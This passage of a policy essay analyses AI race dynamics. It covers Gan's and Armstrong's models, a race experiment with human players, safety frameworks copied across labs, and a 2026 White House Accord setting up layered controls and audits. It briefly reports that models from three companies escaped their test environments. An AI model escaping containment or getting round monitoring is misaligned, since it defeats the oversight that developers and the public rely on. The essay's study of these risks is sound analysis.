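Gan's percentages are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three racing companies would spend half their computing power on capabilities. The model therefore can't show that companies would race that fast. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, and the difference the rule makes shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes companies race at the assumed speed. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, although those surveys did not ask about a takeoff this fast.

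The model also gives companies no reward for serving customers. When there are four or five companies, they use all their computing power for research and safety and have none left for customers. No real company could go without revenue for long, so 81 percent probably overstates what a fourth company would add.

The companies in Gan's model are identical, which is the model's most serious limitation for judging Anthropic. Adding a third company raises the risk from 53 to 75 percent, but that company is as reckless as the first two. A safer company might add less risk, or even reduce it, by persuading the others to be more careful.

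Gan's figures allow a rough estimate of how persuasive the newcomer would have to be. If every company had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, racing would carry a 53.6 percent risk. Two companies that each devote 5 percent face a 53 percent risk. So the newcomer would have to get the whole industry to devote five times the share of its computing power to safety just to cancel the effect of its own arrival. Doubling the share to 10 percent would still leave a 67.5 percent risk. Companies offset part of the benefit by racing harder, and at a 25 percent safety share they put all their remaining computing power into capabilities. If they had to keep some for customers, extra safety work would help more than this comparison suggests.

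The older model can represent a safer newcomer directly, although Armstrong and colleagues did not work out this case. If a third team that always chooses complete safety joins two ordinary teams, with μ and e both at 1 and nobody's capability known, the ordinary teams reduce their safety only slightly, from 0.5 to about 0.48. But the newcomer wins less than 4 percent of the time, so the chance of disaster stays at about 50 percent. A third ordinary team would raise it to 67 percent.

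In this model, a perfectly careful newcomer thus does almost no harm or good. To make a difference, it would need to be much more skilled than the others or have safeguards that barely slow it down. Anthropic might claim both, but its skill also makes it a stronger competitor.

### What people do when they fall behind

Both models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly, which real people often don't. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.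 The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90 percent did not choose Unsafe any less often than those who faced 60 percent, and players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns and found that players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind than when they were ahead, and more often right after their opponent had.

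The effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Being ahead does not seem to have made players more careful if they had just chosen Unsafe. The effect of the opponent's last move was much more reliable (p = 0.001 and 0.002).

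The experiment gives some support to both sides, since a careful company might calm its rivals by behaving safely but alarm them by overtaking them. But a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, including the careful company. Real developers therefore have an additional reason to worry about what their rivals do.

### Less time at each level

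A faster race also leaves less time for safety research, even at companies that never cut corners. In *Against racing to AGI*, a paper mostly about competition between countries, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) ask what happens if racing doubles the speed of development. More capable models then replace each generation in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it or to use it as an assistant in safety work. They have therefore learned less by the time they reach each later level of capability.

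The usual reply is that safety research needs advanced models, so slowing AI would slow safety too. This is one of Anthropic's reasons for building them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can accept this, because their argument is about how much researchers learn between one level of AI capability and the next. But the argument assumes that researchers do about the same amount of safety work each month. If a race halved the time between levels but brought in enough money to double the safety work done each month, researchers would learn as much at each level as before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead expect a race to reduce safety work, because competition encourages companies to move people and computing power from safety to capabilities.

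They also point out that much safety research tries to find out whether a model is dangerous. That knowledge is useful only if somebody can stop when it is, which is harder for a company with a rival close behind. Even so, they are not sure whether a country should refuse to race if it knew for certain that its opponent would race. Their best argument against racing is that no country can be certain what its opponent will do, and that countries can influence their opponents.

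### Did rivals copy Anthropic's framework?

Amodei's "race to the top" argument depends on careful companies changing what others do. Published safety frameworks are probably the best test of this, because anyone can compare the documents and their dates. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta and xAI published theirs in February 2025.

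The frameworks share a basic design. A company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, tests its models for them and promises stronger safeguards once a model has them. OpenAI's first version graded models from low to critical in four areas, including persuasion. Meta started from the catastrophes it wanted to prevent and worked back to the abilities that could cause them. Both companies said they would stop developing a model if they could not bring it below the most dangerous level.

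The order of publication makes it plausible that Anthropic influenced the others, but doesn't prove it. In May 2023 researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had jointly proposed testing models for extreme risks and using the results to decide whether to train or release them, so researchers at all three companies already shared the main idea. Governments were also pressing companies to act. Britain asked them to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks in time for a third, in Paris in February 2025. Google published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit, and Meta and xAI published theirs in the month of the Paris summit.

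Anthropic probably deserves most credit for the speed of OpenAI's response and for giving governments a working example. It probably deserves less for the later frameworks, because companies had already promised them to governments. In Gan's model, it would take a large increase in everyone's safety research to offset the effect of a third company, and a company can publish a framework without doing any more safety research.

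Companies can also imitate each other's exceptions. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its exception for dangerous rivals, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may have come up with this independently, since any company that fears losing customers has a reason to want such a clause. But if Anthropic's example encouraged other companies to adopt the frameworks, it may have encouraged the exceptions too.

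Anthropic made its biggest change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. Other companies could not respond by abandoning their frameworks, because SB 53 already required each to have one, but they could still weaken them. Seven months later, Anthropic and its main American competitors signed a joint safety agreement that included no commitment to pause.

### The White House Accord

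President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Five of the companies train frontier models: Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The sixth, Nvidia, makes most of the chips they use. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

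1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use. They should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and prevent models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
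4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements and includes no penalties, though it leaves open the possibility that the measures will become law. It does not require companies to publish their audit results, and it does not limit how fast they develop AI.

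Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers on AI, treated it as an accomplishment in itself. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to a run of alarming safety failures. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had escaped test environments, and its first layer explicitly addresses that problem. The accord is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's good example improved its rivals' behaviour, since embarrassment about hacking would explain most of it.

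According to Gan, the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by speeding up. It could reduce the danger if the audits lead companies to do more or better safety research. In Gan's model, companies respond to more productive safety research by racing harder, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. Most of the benefit would remain, which is a reason to want stronger audits as well as a limit on speed. Gan does not model whether the audits would work.

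The regular meetings may matter more than the four layers, since companies that already meet to agree on safety standards could also discuss a common pace of development. Competition law is an obstacle because regulators are suspicious of rivals who agree to slow down together. A government could remove that obstacle by setting the pace itself, but the accord avoids this.

### Handing over the lead

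People who want careful companies to keep racing often argue that if only careful companies adopt safeguards, careless ones will take the lead. Armstrong and colleagues' scoring rule, c − s, already reflects this idea, because a team loses ground for every precaution it takes. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the case in general terms. Investors facing a large and uncertain loss normally do better to wait. But waiting gives a racer no advantage when a catastrophe would strike everyone, whoever caused it, so racers act on the fear of coming second. If they think that coming second would be infinitely bad, they will remove any safeguard that slows them down.

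Suppose a careful company has a 70 percent chance of building the decisive system before its careless rival does. The careful company's system would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the rival's would have a 60 percent chance. The overall risk is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60, or 32 percent. Now suppose new safeguards halve the danger of the careful company's system to 10 percent but slow the company so much that its chance of winning falls to 40 percent. The overall risk rises to 40 percent. With these invented numbers, the safeguards reduce the overall risk only if the company's chance of winning stays above 56 percent.

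But the careless rival may become more careful in response. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the chance of disaster with three ordinary teams is 67 percent if μ and e are 1. If one team switches to complete safety and the others know it, that team gives up the lead, and its chance of winning falls from 33 percent to less than 4 percent. But the other two now compete mainly with each other, so they raise their safety from 0.33 to about 0.48, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. If they don't notice the switch or don't believe it, the chance of disaster falls only to 66 percent. A company that wants its restraint to make its rivals more careful therefore has to let them verify it, and private audits like those in the accord may not be enough.

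The argument also depends on how long a safeguard delays a company. In Gan's calibration, falling six weeks behind two equal rivals lowers a company's chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 31 percent. Six weeks is the minimum length of the delay Anthropic announced in November. A year's delay would lower the chance to about 17 percent. The risk of losing the lead is therefore a fairly good argument against a long pause by one company, but a poor one against a few weeks of extra testing.

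Who would take the lead also matters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although companies often name it as the careless rival. The paper warns that an American rush could provoke the competition it is supposed to win. If the paper is right about China, the company most likely to overtake Anthropic during a pause is another American one, which signed the same accord and could be regulated by the same government.

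This argument against safeguards also applies to starting a careful company. If caution makes a company lose its lead, then a new company founded on caution will either fall behind or become less cautious to keep up. It can avoid both outcomes only if it is better than its rivals at building AI, or if rules slow everyone down.
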